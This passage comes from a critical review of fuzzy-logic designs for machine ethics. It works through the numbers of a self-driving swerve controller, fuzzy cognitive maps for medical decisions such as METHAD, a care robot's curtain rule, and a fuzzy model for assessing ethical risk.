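Every grey verdict is now clear, and the two designs disagree in every row. Fuzzy logic can implement either policy equally well and gives no reason to prefer one. The designer has to decide whether duty or effects should take priority, although the combining controller was supposed to resolve that conflict.

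The extra rules also make one evaluator almost redundant. Under the duty-first rules, a right/wrong score of 8 produces 6.44 whether the good/bad score is 3 or 8. The good/bad score affects the verdict only between 5 and 6, where its curves cross. Two other pairs of rules would keep both evaluators in use. The car could take over only if doing so is rated both right and good, or whenever it is rated either. Choosing between these pairs is also a moral decision, between protecting the driver's autonomy and preventing accidents. A designer who wanted real trade-offs would need finer categories, such as "slightly wrong" and "very good", and would have to decide the verdict for each combination.

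This difficulty also arises for Węgrzyn's more general proposal in *Towards Improving the Decision-Making Process of Artificial Intelligence Devices*, which recommends fuzzy logic for moral dilemmas. Węgrzyn counts a situation as a dilemma only when the options conflict, none outranks another, and every choice has immoral consequences. Węgrzyn points out that ranking the options makes one of them morally inferior, so the situation is no longer a dilemma. On that definition, the duty-first and effects-first rules remove the dilemma by stipulating a ranking. Węgrzyn would instead combine fuzzy sets with the decision-maker's preferences, and use existing norms and judgements collected from many people to describe vague concepts such as good and justice. But Węgrzyn builds no controller and gives no formula for turning the preferences into a choice. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) similarly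 criticises existing fuzzy approaches to ethical reasoning as conceptual, descriptive or limited to risk assessment.

### The swerve dilemma

Narayanan tests a version of the controller on a dilemma. A child is crossing the road, and the car is too close to stop in time. It can brake and continue straight, or brake and swerve onto the pavement, where it will almost certainly kill an adult. Narayanan describes dilemmas as cases in which a right action has bad outcomes or a wrong action has good ones, so the design has to handle the combinations that the take-over rules omit.

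The right/wrong evaluator receives the risk of death from going straight and the risk of death from swerving, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Swerving is right if going straight is high risk and swerving is low risk, and wrong if the risks are reversed. The good/bad evaluator receives only the age of the pedestrian ahead. If the pedestrian is young, avoiding them is good. Narayanan words the rule for pedestrians who are not young cautiously, as "not taking avoiding action is not bad", but the corresponding output curve is labelled "avoid is bad".

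The combining controller again has two rules. It swerves if the right/wrong score is high and avoiding the pedestrian is good, and it goes straight if the right/wrong score is low and avoiding them is bad. Its input curves are bell-shaped and never reach zero, so both rules always fire at least a little. The controller therefore always produces an output, but it has no principle for deciding cases where one assessment favors swerving and the other favors going straight.

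The two death risks can both be high, as they are in Narayanan's own example, and the right/wrong evaluator has no rule for that either. It returns 5.5. The published curves give these verdicts for four situations, where a higher number favours swerving:

| Risk straight ahead | Risk from swerving | Pedestrian ahead | Right/wrong | Good/bad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Child | 7.75 | 6.94 | 6.57 |
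| High | Low | Aged 60 | 7.75 | 3.57 | 6.05 |
| High | High | Child | 5.50 | 6.94 | 5.96 |
| High | High | Aged 60 | 5.50 | 3.57 | 4.47 |

Narayanan ran the simulation with fixed time steps. The risk of going straight went through one cycle, the risk of swerving through two and the pedestrian's age through four. This produced 26 samples, whose verdicts had a mean of 5.52 and a median of 6.02. Narayanan assigned cases below the median to "brake and go straight ahead" and cases above it to "brake and swerve".

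In the case that motivates the experiment, with a child ahead and an adult on the pavement, the verdict is 5.96. This is below the median, which is used as the cut-off, so the car drives straight into the child. It would have swerved with a cut-off at the mean or at 5, which is halfway between the peaks of the two output curves. Under the cut-offs from the take-over experiment, the case would have been grey. A median also depends on which cases are in the sample and puts about half of them on each side, whatever their moral features. With more empty pavements in the simulation, the median would probably have been higher and the same verdict further below it.

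### Three learned rules

NNge, the program that had learned rules from the take-over simulation, derived three from the 26 samples. Narayanan reports no cross-validation for them.

| Outcome | Age of pedestrian ahead | Right/wrong score for swerving | Good/bad score for avoiding | Other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 30.1 or more | 3.23 to 7.77 | 3.54 to 3.94 | None |
| Swerve | 0.2 to 20 | 7.71 or more | 6.96 or more | Risk straight ahead at least 3.6 |
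| Go straight | 2.6 to 24.9 | 3.25 to 5.5 | 6.3 or more | Risk from swerving at least 7.92 |

The last row covers the child and the adult. The car swerves for a young pedestrian only when the pavement is fairly safe. Narayanan concludes that the car follows the principle of sparing a child to some extent, but not always.

The rule for pedestrians over 30 is more troubling. Narayanan reads its range of 3.2 to 7.8 as a moderate to high risk of death from swerving, but the score measures how right it is to swerve. A score of 7.77 requires a high risk ahead and a *low* risk on the pavement. Since NNge takes its limits from the examples it merges, at least one simulated car apparently drove on towards a pedestrian over 30 when it could have swerved fairly safely. The published curves put such a case at about 6.05 for a 60-year-old, just above the cutoff, so a small difference in settings or rounding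 may have decided the outcome. Narayanan writes that the age rule does not permit cars to run over older pedestrians and applies only when somebody will be injured whatever the car does, but nothing in the rules enforces that condition.

### Comparing risks of death

Narayanan calls the right/wrong side of the design deontological, but its only inputs in the dilemma are two risks of death. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023), which models a similar car dilemma, treats choosing the least harmful action in an emergency as the consequentialist approach. On that view, both of Narayanan's evaluators judge outcomes, since one considers who is likely to die and the other considers the age of one of the people at risk, so a conflict between them is not a conflict between duty and consequences.

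The label has some justification. A person can have a duty not to impose serious risks on others, and judging whether an action breaks that duty requires estimating the risks. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the transport minister, argues on grounds that are not purely utilitarian that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduces the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone knows who will be in an accident, such a policy is in everybody's interest, including that of the eventual victims. The commission compares it to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

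But the commission also sets limits that a comparison of risks cannot express. It says a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others, and it regards killing by an automated vehicle as wrong without exception. Its members could not agree about cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. To apply any of this, an evaluator would have to account for whether the adult on the pavement was in danger before the car swerved, but Narayanan's evaluator would return the same score either way.

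The evaluator also doesn't compare the risks very well. On both scales, low risk ends at 3 and every reading from 3 to 10 is fully high. If going straight has a risk of 9 and swerving has a risk of 3, both are "high" and neither rule fires, although a consequentialist would see a large difference. If all readings are equally likely and independent, neither rule fires in about 62 percent of cases.

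### Age and the German rule

Rule 9 of the German commission's report applies directly to the other evaluator. When an accident is unavoidable, the rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, and it lists age first. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, it prohibits those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved, which on a natural reading protects the adult on the pavement.

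Age is the only input to the good/bad evaluator in Narayanan's design, so changing the curves cannot make the design comply with the ban. When both death risks are high, replacing a child with a 60-year-old lowers the verdict from 5.96 to 4.47. All three learned rules also contain an age limit.

A preference for the young also fails the commission's test of equal risk reduction, because it moves risk from children to older pedestrians. People who are already 60 when the first such cars appear would bear the extra risk without ever having had the protection, so the preference would not benefit everyone over a lifetime, even though everyone is young once. The controller measures only the age of the person ahead, so it would still treat swerving as good if there were a second child on the pavement. It therefore does not implement even the principle that a child's life counts for more than an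 adult's.

Germany's federal government welcomed the report in August 2017 and promised a binding legal framework that would bar programmers from classifying people by personal characteristics (Bundesregierung, 2017). The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles likewise forbid any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Under the same rules, manufacturers should consider how vulnerable road users are, so a car can be more careful around pedestrians without estimating their ages.

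Narayanan calls the principles of both dilemma evaluators uncontroversial, but the commission had prohibited the use of age about eighteen months before the date on Narayanan's paper. The commission's rules do not prove that age is morally irrelevant, and Narayanan presents swerving to save the child as only one possible decision.

### Disagreement and stated reasons

Narayanan expects objections to the car's decisions and replies that dilemmas naturally produce disagreement. Narayanan considers it more important that the car can give reasons for its decisions.

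The reply is fair up to a point. Human drivers, judges and philosophers would also disagree about the child and the adult, so it would be odd to demand that a controller satisfy all of them. The German commission itself holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Readable rules also make objections easier to raise, since anyone can see that this controller uses age. The commission also asks for transparency and for an independent body to review the guidance for programming automated vehicles.

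Stated reasons help only if they explain the decision. In the case of the child and the adult, a complete explanation would be that the duty evaluator had no applicable rule and returned 5.5, that avoiding a young pedestrian scored 6.94, and that the resulting score of 5.96 was below the median of 26 simulated cases. The child's parents could check every step, but they would still want to know why the median should decide, and Narayanan gives no moral reason for it.

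## Fuzzy models that weigh several duties, rules and experiences

A designer can write out the missing rules for two evaluators, because two scores that are each either high or low have only four combinations. Twenty such scores have more than a million. A model with many inputs can instead give each one a weight and add up the weighted inputs, so the designer doesn't have to settle every combination in advance. In the models below, the weights come from an agent's mood, the wording of a case report, or the past verdicts of ethicists.

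### Stopping for a pedestrian

To make agents behave in a believable, human-like way, Cervantes, Rodríguez and colleagues (2013) proposed a model in *Cognitive Process of Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents* in which an agent's mood and emotional state determine how important each criterion is. In 2016 the team published a fuller model, based partly on research into the human brain. It uses the agent's preferences, its good and bad past experiences, ethical rules and its current emotional state, and merges the assessments into a single cue for choosing an option.

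The team worked through two cases. In one, a car can either stop to give way to a pedestrian or continue driving. Each option has its own fuzzy rules for a primary evaluation and its own list of remembered experiences. The fuzzy ethical rules are the same in both cases.

The simplest way to merge such assessments is a weighted average. The following numbers are invented, but they show what can happen if mood sets the weights:

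| Assessment | Stop | Continue | Weight when calm | Weight when irritated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Past experience | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ethical rules | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Stopping scores 0.66 and continuing 0.34 when the agent is calm, but the scores change to 0.38 and 0.62 when it is irritated, so the car drives on even though nothing about the pedestrian or the rules has changed. This is quite believable as a model of a bad-tempered human driver, but it is a poor guide to what a car should do. A designer who wanted both could let mood affect preferences while keeping the weight of the ethical rules fixed.

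Past experience raises a similar problem. If the model rates experiences by how they turned out, it rewards luck. A driver who has passed ten waiting pedestrians without hitting anyone would have ten good experiences of not stopping. The model could instead rate experiences by whether the driver chose rightly, but then somebody has to make that moral judgement first.

Two worked cases can show that a model runs, but not how often its choices are right. Dyoub and Lisi note that most work on implementing machine ethics likewise has no evaluation or only an informal one.

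### How a fuzzy cognitive map settles

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of concepts joined by weighted links. Bart Kosko developed the method by combining fuzzy logic with neural networks. Each concept has a value, here between 0 and 1, and each link has a weight, usually between −1 and 1. A positive weight means more of one concept leads to more of another, and a negative weight means it leads to less. A basic map has no if-then rules and needs no defuzzification.

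At each step, every concept gets a new value, which depends on the current values of the concepts that link to it:

new value of concept *i* = f(w₁ᵢA₁ + w₂ᵢA₂ + … + wₙᵢAₙ), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here A₁ is the current value of concept 1, and w₁ᵢ is the weight of the link from concept 1 to concept *i*. The S-shaped function f turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The computer repeats the step until the values stop changing, but in some maps they never settle and instead cycle or behave chaotically.

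Suppose a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help a great deal. A small map of this case has three concepts: benefit, autonomy (respect for the patient's refusal) and treat. Benefit supports treating with a weight of 0.8, and autonomy counts against it with a weight of −1. Treating the patient reduces autonomy, with a weight of −0.8. The designer holds benefit at 1 because it is a fact about the case, and starts autonomy at 1 and treat at 0.

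In the first step, treat becomes f(0.8 × 1 − 1 × 1) = f(−0.2) = 0.45, and autonomy becomes f(−0.8 × 0) = f(0) = 0.50. In the second step, treat becomes f(0.8 − 0.50) = 0.57, and autonomy becomes f(−0.8 × 0.45) = 0.41.

| Step | Benefit (held) | Autonomy | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Settled | 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

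If anything above 0.5 counts as a recommendation to treat, the doctors should override the refusal. Autonomy started at its maximum, but the formula replaces each concept's value at every step, and no link in this map supports autonomy. A concept with only negative incoming links cannot exceed 0.5 after the first step.

The designer could also hold autonomy at 1, since the refusal is a fact about the case too. Treat would then settle at 0.45, and the recommendation would be to respect the refusal. The weights are the same in both versions, so the moral question is decided by a seemingly technical choice about whether to fix a value or leave it free.

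### A liver transplant and a low score for justice

Omari and Mohammadian (2016), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics*, use a fuzzy cognitive map to handle conflicts between duties. Following W. D. Ross, they combine duties about consequences with duties about justice and rights. For medical cases, they adopt Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles, which are widely used in clinical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (not harming the patient) and justice (distributing care fairly). They add veracity (honesty).

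The test case is a patient with liver cancer who wants a transplant. The operation offers a 5 to 15 percent chance of surviving a year free of cancer, and the drugs that go with it have serious side effects. The patient thinks the chance is worth the burden. Two physicians decide against putting the patient on the transplant list because livers are scarce and another patient might benefit more.

The program uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts by their patterns of word use, to measure how closely the case report resembles a description of each principle. Veracity and non-maleficence scored 0.73, beneficence 0.67, autonomy 0.60 and justice 0.56. Omari and Mohammadian had expected a much higher score for justice, around 0.80. Fuzzy rules then use these scores to adjust the strength of the links in the map.

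Similarity is a strange source for a moral weight because it doesn't show whether a principle supports or opposes an action. Two reports may use much the same words when justice requires a transplant in one and forbids it in the other. A principle can also matter a great deal in a case even if the report barely mentions it.

The finished map has eight active concepts. All of them start at 1, and the values settle within about ten steps. The published weights reproduce the result for treatment:

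| Concept | Settled value | Weight of link to treatment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.979 | 0.7 | 0.686 |
| Beneficence | 0.963 | 0.6 | 0.578 |
| Justice | 0.086 | −1.0 | −0.086 |
| Veracity | 0.643 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid killing | 0.933 | 1.0 | 0.933 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.948 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient health | 0.984 | 0.6 | 0.590 |
| Sum | | | 2.701 |

Treatment therefore settles at f(2.701) = 0.937. Non-maleficence has no direct link to treatment, although the side effects were one of the reasons against the transplant.

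Omari and Mohammadian take the low value for justice to mean that justice was severely limiting the patient's treatment and should be ignored. They call this the appropriate decision and see it as preliminary support for their method. But they also write that refusing the transplant would be the most appropriate action in such a case, and that their program lacked the concepts and tools to assess the situation in depth. By their own account, the map's result seems to have been wrong.

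Justice scored so low because every link into it has a negative or zero weight, so its value can't stay above 0.5, however scarce livers are. The starting values make no difference either. If justice starts at 1 and everything else at 0, the map settles in the same state as before. Every negative link in the map has justice at one end, so this is the most favourable start for justice, and all other starts therefore lead to the same state.

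If a designer treats scarcity as a fact and holds justice at 1 throughout, treatment still settles at 0.84, so no degree of concern for other patients could make this map advise against the transplant. Omari and Mohammadian present cognitive maps as a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, but the weights in this map determined the outcome before the first step.

They suggest but did not run a better test, which would compare a machine's decision and its reasons with those of a trained ethicist facing the same dilemma.

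### METHAD and its 69 cases

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), a team in Munich, compared a fuzzy cognitive map with ethicists' judgements. Their paper, *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, describes METHAD, a program that advises whether to carry out a medical treatment. Its output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

METHAD's users enter up to twenty facts about a case. They estimate how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, what harm the treatment might do, and what would happen without it. They also enter the patient's values, such as whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one and how much risk they accept. For autonomy, users indicate whether the patient is of age and rate their capacity to decide on a four-level scale. If capacity is impaired, users also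 indicate how well any advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

The map has 21 concepts and 54 links. It covers beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy but leaves out justice, because philosophers and health systems disagree about how to distribute care fairly. Meier and colleagues observe that the four principles were meant to avoid disputes between the major ethical theories, but that a similar dispute arises over the principle of justice. METHAD's recommendation would therefore depend on the liver patient's prospects and wishes but not on the other people waiting for a liver.

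Ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to link. A genetic algorithm then found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the given answers, combines them into a new generation with occasional random changes, and repeats this until the results stop improving.

The training data came from 69 cases in published collections. The collections often suggested an answer, and where they did not, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The researchers also added variations of the cases, changing one fact at a time, so that the algorithm could learn which facts should affect the decision.

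They trained the method on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the other third, using three different splits. For each split, they trained ten models and averaged the results, counting an output of 0.5 or more as approval.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
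| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The output differed from the given answer by an average of 0.11 in training cases and 0.23 in unseen ones. Such a gap is normal for a small data set. The figures for single types of case are very uncertain. The 27 percent for mental health, for example, is based on only three cases.

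The 75 percent agreement is much better evidence than Narayanan's 100 percent, because the answers came from outside the program. It is still hard to say how good that score is. If two thirds of the answers favoured treatment, a program that always output yes would score 67 percent. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. An output of 0.55 counts as agreement with an answer of 1, while 0.45 counts as disagreement with 0.6, even though the second error is smaller.

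### When a patient refuses

METHAD initially did poorly on cases where competent patients refuse very beneficial treatment, the textbook example being a Jehovah's Witness who rejects a blood transfusion. Most ethicists think doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, but METHAD's outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the given answers.

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, traces the error to the training cases. Patients usually want treatments with large benefits and small risks, so autonomy and medical benefit favored the same decision in the vast majority of cases. There were too few refusals for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can override everything else. The team added variations in which autonomy decided the outcome, which probably helps explain why refusals have the best results in the table.

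The structure of the map may have contributed. Full decision-making capacity should strengthen both a request for treatment and a refusal, so it should raise the output for a patient who requests treatment and lower it for one who refuses. But a link with a fixed weight always moves the output in the same direction. A map can only approximate the right effect by passing values through intermediate concepts, and with few refusals to learn from, the algorithm was unlikely to learn that arrangement.

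Adding up weighted reasons also makes it difficult to represent a veto. A competent person's refusal is supposed to settle the matter, however large the benefit. In a sum, a large enough benefit can outweigh the refusal unless the refusal's weight exceeds the greatest possible total of the opposing reasons.

In one worked example of a refusal, METHAD's output rises steeply and then falls until it advises against treatment. Meier and colleagues describe this as the program calculating the medical benefit and then taking the refusal into account. The order probably results from the map's layout, since a fact that reaches the output through fewer links affects it sooner. The recommendation depends only on the value at which the output settles, and the path to that value need not resemble a doctor's deliberation.

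### Objections, a reply and later work

The proposal attracted a lot of comment. Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, the project's web page, list 26 publications or groups of authors who have discussed it. The team replied to some of them in a paper that also considers whether it is desirable to apply machine intelligence to ethical decisions at all. IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), a page from the Munich institute that funded the project, gives its title as *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*

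The original paper addresses some objections, including one to the four principles themselves. The philosopher Rosemarie Tong holds that morality is more than following rules or applying principles appropriately. Meier and colleagues accept that other approaches, such as reasoning from similar past cases or from a patient's life story, sometimes suit a problem better. They therefore limit METHAD to situations in which people would also find guidance from the four principles appropriate. This restriction is reasonable, but somebody has to recognise those situations before using the program.

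Another objection is that a fixed list of questions may omit the fact that matters. If METHAD had no input for harm to a patient's quality of life, it would learn to recommend treatment that adds a year of excruciating pain. Meier and colleagues admit that only larger clinical trials would show whether twenty inputs are enough. They also concede that the program is less transparent than a well-run discussion among ethicists, and that doctors and patients need a way to override or appeal its recommendations.

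METHAD has remained a research prototype. The technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), suggests it could be used for informal guidance and teaching. A 2023 systematic review, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, lists it as a proof of concept. In 2026 Meier still reports 75 percent agreement on unseen cases and considers this far too low for clinical use.

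By then, language models had become the obvious alternative. Meier discusses a 2023 test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that she and her baby need. It handled beneficence and justice well, but its answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone was ethically the same as overriding it for the baby's sake as well. It gave too little weight to a competent refusal, as METHAD had. The 2023 model is long out of date, and Meier warns against assuming that its successors share its faults.

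The two kinds of system also fail in different ways. A language model gives reasons in words, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes an adviser built from several language models, adds that such a model can give a different answer when asked about the same dilemma again. METHAD with fixed weights returns the same number every time, and anyone can inspect the links behind it, but it does not produce an argument. Meier's ideal tool would combine a definite numerical judgement with a verbal justification. The justification would have to match the calculation, and a fluent explanation written by a separate language model might not.

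### What a learned weight means

METHAD's genetic algorithm keeps weights that help the outputs match the answers it was fitted to, and some of those answers were predictions of what a committee would decide. A larger learned weight for autonomy than for beneficence therefore would not show that autonomy is the more important duty. If committees tend to give too little weight to the wishes of disabled patients, the best-fitting weights will have the same bias.

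The repair of the refusal problem shows that a factor's influence in the model can differ from its moral importance. Competent refusals had been too rare in the training data for their importance to show, so the team changed the mix of cases to give autonomy more influence.

A limited set of cases may also not be enough to determine the weights. If autonomy and benefit nearly always favor the same decision, a map that relies mostly on autonomy can match the answers as well as one that relies mostly on benefit. Narayanan's regression had the same problem with two scores that rose and fell together. METHAD has 54 weights, and each model learned them from 46 original cases and their variations, so quite different sets of weights could have fitted the cases about equally well.

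Even a correct weight is an unreliable guide to how much a concept affects the outcome. In the transplant map, justice has the strongest possible negative link to treatment, yet holding justice at its maximum only lowers treatment from 0.94 to 0.84, because many other concepts raise it. If the combined input from those other concepts had been only 0.5, the same link would have lowered treatment from 0.62 to 0.38 and reversed the recommendation.

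The more ambitious reading has some merit. People often work out how much a duty matters by considering cases, and a careful ethicist's verdicts are evidence about it. The variations that change a single fact are especially useful. If the ethicists' answer changes when only the patient's capacity changes, we learn something about capacity that a correlation alone would not show. Meier and colleagues also point out that ethicists can check the learned links against their own views. For example, a map in which greater harm made treatment more advisable would plainly be wrong, however well it scored.

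The ten models for each of the three splits produced thirty sets of weights, which can be compared as a further check. If all thirty rank the duties in much the same way, the ranking at least reflects a pattern in the ethicists' verdicts. If the rankings differ but the models score equally well, any one model's weights are poor evidence of how important the duties are, even when its recommendations are good.

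## Fuzzy estimates that feed a fixed set of moral rules

In METHAD, the importance of each duty depends on dozens of learned weights, so nobody can tell which duty comes first just by looking at them. Other designers make the ranking explicit. They use fuzzy logic only to grade the facts, such as how ill or upset a person is, and write a short list of rules that turn the grades into an action.

### A request to open the curtains

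In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Ziba Assadi and Paola Inverardi work with a rule for a nursing home care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, but even then it opens them if the user is highly distressed. This is a SLEEC rule, a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rule that developers write in everyday language, with exceptions attached.

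Earlier formal versions of the rule treated "unless" as a kind of "or". Assadi and Inverardi argue that this leads to logical inconsistencies, so they use a chain of conditions instead:

- If the user is dressed, then open the curtains.
- Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, then do not open them.
- Otherwise, open them.

The robot works out whether the user is dressed from scores the user has given to garments. In the example, a dress scores 1, nightwear or a robe 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, socks or a hat 0.1, and jewellery 0. The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. The user counts as dressed if any one garment reaches the threshold, and otherwise the program adds up the scores. A user wearing only a sock and a hat, scored at 0.12 and 0.11 in this calculation, has a total of 0.23 and counts as undressed.

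The program counts each distinct score only once, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. But it also counts different garments with the same score only once. If a user rated tops and trousers at 0.5 each, the program would therefore class them as undressed in a shirt and trousers.

The distress score uses the user's age (young, middle-aged or old) and their blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature (each low, medium or high). Each fuzzy rule assigns one combination of these terms to low, medium or high distress. Four inputs with three terms each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, so a complete rule base needs 81 rules. Assadi and Inverardi give a maximum of 243 rules, but that figure multiplies the 81 combinations by the three distress levels. A rule base with all 243 would assign every combination to low, medium and high distress at once.

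Low, medium and high distress have typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The distress score D* is the average of these values, weighted by how strongly each rule fires:

D* = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + … + D₈₁w₈₁) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈₁)

Here D₁ is the typical value for the conclusion of rule 1, and w₁ is the rule's firing strength.

In the worked case, D* is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi don't show the arithmetic, but if only the rules for medium and high distress fire, the high-distress rules must have 45 percent of the total weight, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. They treat any score above 0.6 as high distress because, they say, high distress then outweighs medium. By their formula, this happens only above 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed.

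The limits for heart rate also look doubtful. For a 40-year-old, anything from 90 to 153 beats a minute counts as medium. Those figures are 50 and 85 percent of 180, the usual estimate of the maximum heart rate at that age, and they match the range people aim for during exercise. A heart rate of 150 in a user who is sitting still would therefore count as only medium.

### Swapping two lines

The same policy can take a form that makes its priorities easier to see:

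- If the user is highly distressed, then open the curtains.
- Otherwise, if the user is undressed, then do not open them.
- Otherwise, open them.

A designer who thought privacy more important could swap the first two lines and leave every curve, score and threshold alone:

| User | Distress first | Privacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, distress 0.6 or below | Keep closed | Keep closed |
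| Undressed, distress above 0.6 | Open | Keep closed |

For the user with a distress score of 0.635, the two versions give opposite answers. The fuzzy arithmetic determines which row applies, and the order of the rules determines how the robot treats the conflict in the last row.

The robot responds to changes in the user's state but does not trade privacy off against distress, although Assadi and Inverardi describe their method as dynamically balancing competing considerations. The robot requires the same amount of distress before opening the curtains whether the user has a dressing score of 0.79 or no clothes on.

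This order is easier to dispute than Narayanan's combining controller, where the slopes of the curves produced a slight lean towards good effects. Anyone who objects to the curtain policy can point to the line they would move. The order also has a legitimate basis in this example, because the user has asked the robot to open the curtains if she is highly distressed, even when she is undressed.

The thresholds still contain moral judgements. A doctor can advise on how to measure distress, but medicine does not determine how much distress justifies exposing an undressed person to the street. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would protect privacy more often without changing the order of the rules. The list of actions matters too. Bringing the user a robe scores 0.8 and would end the conflict, but the rules only allow the robot to open the curtains or leave them closed.

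### A patient who refuses medicine

Dyoub and Lisi, who reject designs that mix ethical theories, start from ethical risk assessment and want a robot to do part of it itself. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe ethical risk assessment as ordinary safety risk assessment extended to include ethical risks, and compare it to the work of research ethics committees.

In Dyoub and Lisi's example, a competent adult patient refuses her medicine, and the care robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It bases the choice on two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of her illness and one for her mental condition. In the first version, described in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, a doctor supplies the severity rating, while the robot judges her mental condition from conversation, movement and facial expressions.

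The fuzzy rules in the 2025 model turn the two ratings into a risk of physical harm, and three further rules turn the risk into an action. Low risk means accepting the refusal, medium risk means trying later, and high risk means trying now. Together they give this table:

| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try later | Try now |
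| High | Try later | Try now | Try now |

Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the experts are in it. The program multiplies the rule's firing strength by this factor. The low-risk rule, for example, has a factor of 0.80, so the model's support for "low risk" can never exceed 0.80, however clear the facts are.

In 2025, Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the module that calculates risk. In *fEDM+* (2026), they report a complete Python version, but they have not yet automated the checks on its rules.

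### Checking the rules with a Petri net

Those checks use a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram made of circles called places and bars called transitions. Each place stands for a statement, such as "severity is high", and each transition stands for a rule. A token in a place means its statement holds to some degree. When every place that leads into a transition has a token, the transition fires and puts a token in the place for the rule's conclusion.

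Dyoub and Lisi first split every rule that contains "or", which turns the model's six rules into twelve. They then start from a combination of facts and trace which transitions can fire. Low severity and a good mental condition, for instance, lead to low risk, and low risk leads to accepting the refusal. A graph of all the states that the net can reach reveals four kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
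|---|---|
| Missing rules | A rule needs a condition that no fact or other rule supplies |
| Inconsistent rules | The same facts lead to a conclusion and to its opposite |
| Circular rules | A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A |
| Redundant rules | Two rules have the same conditions and the same conclusion |

They found none of these errors in the medicine model. The method could also have revealed the six combinations of low and high risk that Narayanan's evaluators have no rule for.

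A rule base can pass all four checks and still contain a bad rule. The first version of the risk module had five levels for each rating and exactly one conclusion for each of the 25 combinations. If severity was high, an average mental condition meant very high risk, but a bad one meant only high risk. It is hard to think of a medical reason for this, and checking the form of the rules would not reveal the problem.

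A simulator can also test whether a machine carries out its decision. Smith (2022), in *Design of Ethical Autonomous Agents for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Fuzzy Logic*, built a system for a drone that must make an emergency landing and choose between options with different ethical implications. Its fuzzy rules follow utilitarianism. Smith connected the system to the flight simulator X-Plane to confirm that the aircraft implemented the choice correctly, and added a graphical display of the reasons for the choice. A successful landing in the simulator is evidence that the software works, but someone who rejects utilitarianism could still object to the choice of landing site.

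### Comparing the model with experts

To validate their rules, Dyoub and Lisi compare the model with a referent, a second model that records what domain experts expect. The two test cases from 2025 use the version of the model with long-term consequences added.

In the first, severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The high-risk rule has a certainty factor of 0.90, so the model supports "high risk" to degree min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.90 = 0.72. The experts required more than 0.70, so the model passes.

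In the second case, which fails, severity is medium to degree 0.9, mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The model supports "low risk" to degree min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.64, which keeps its support for trying later below the required 0.70. The published calculation leaves out the certainty factor of the rule that selects the action, which is also 0.80. Including it, as the method requires, lowers the result to 0.51.

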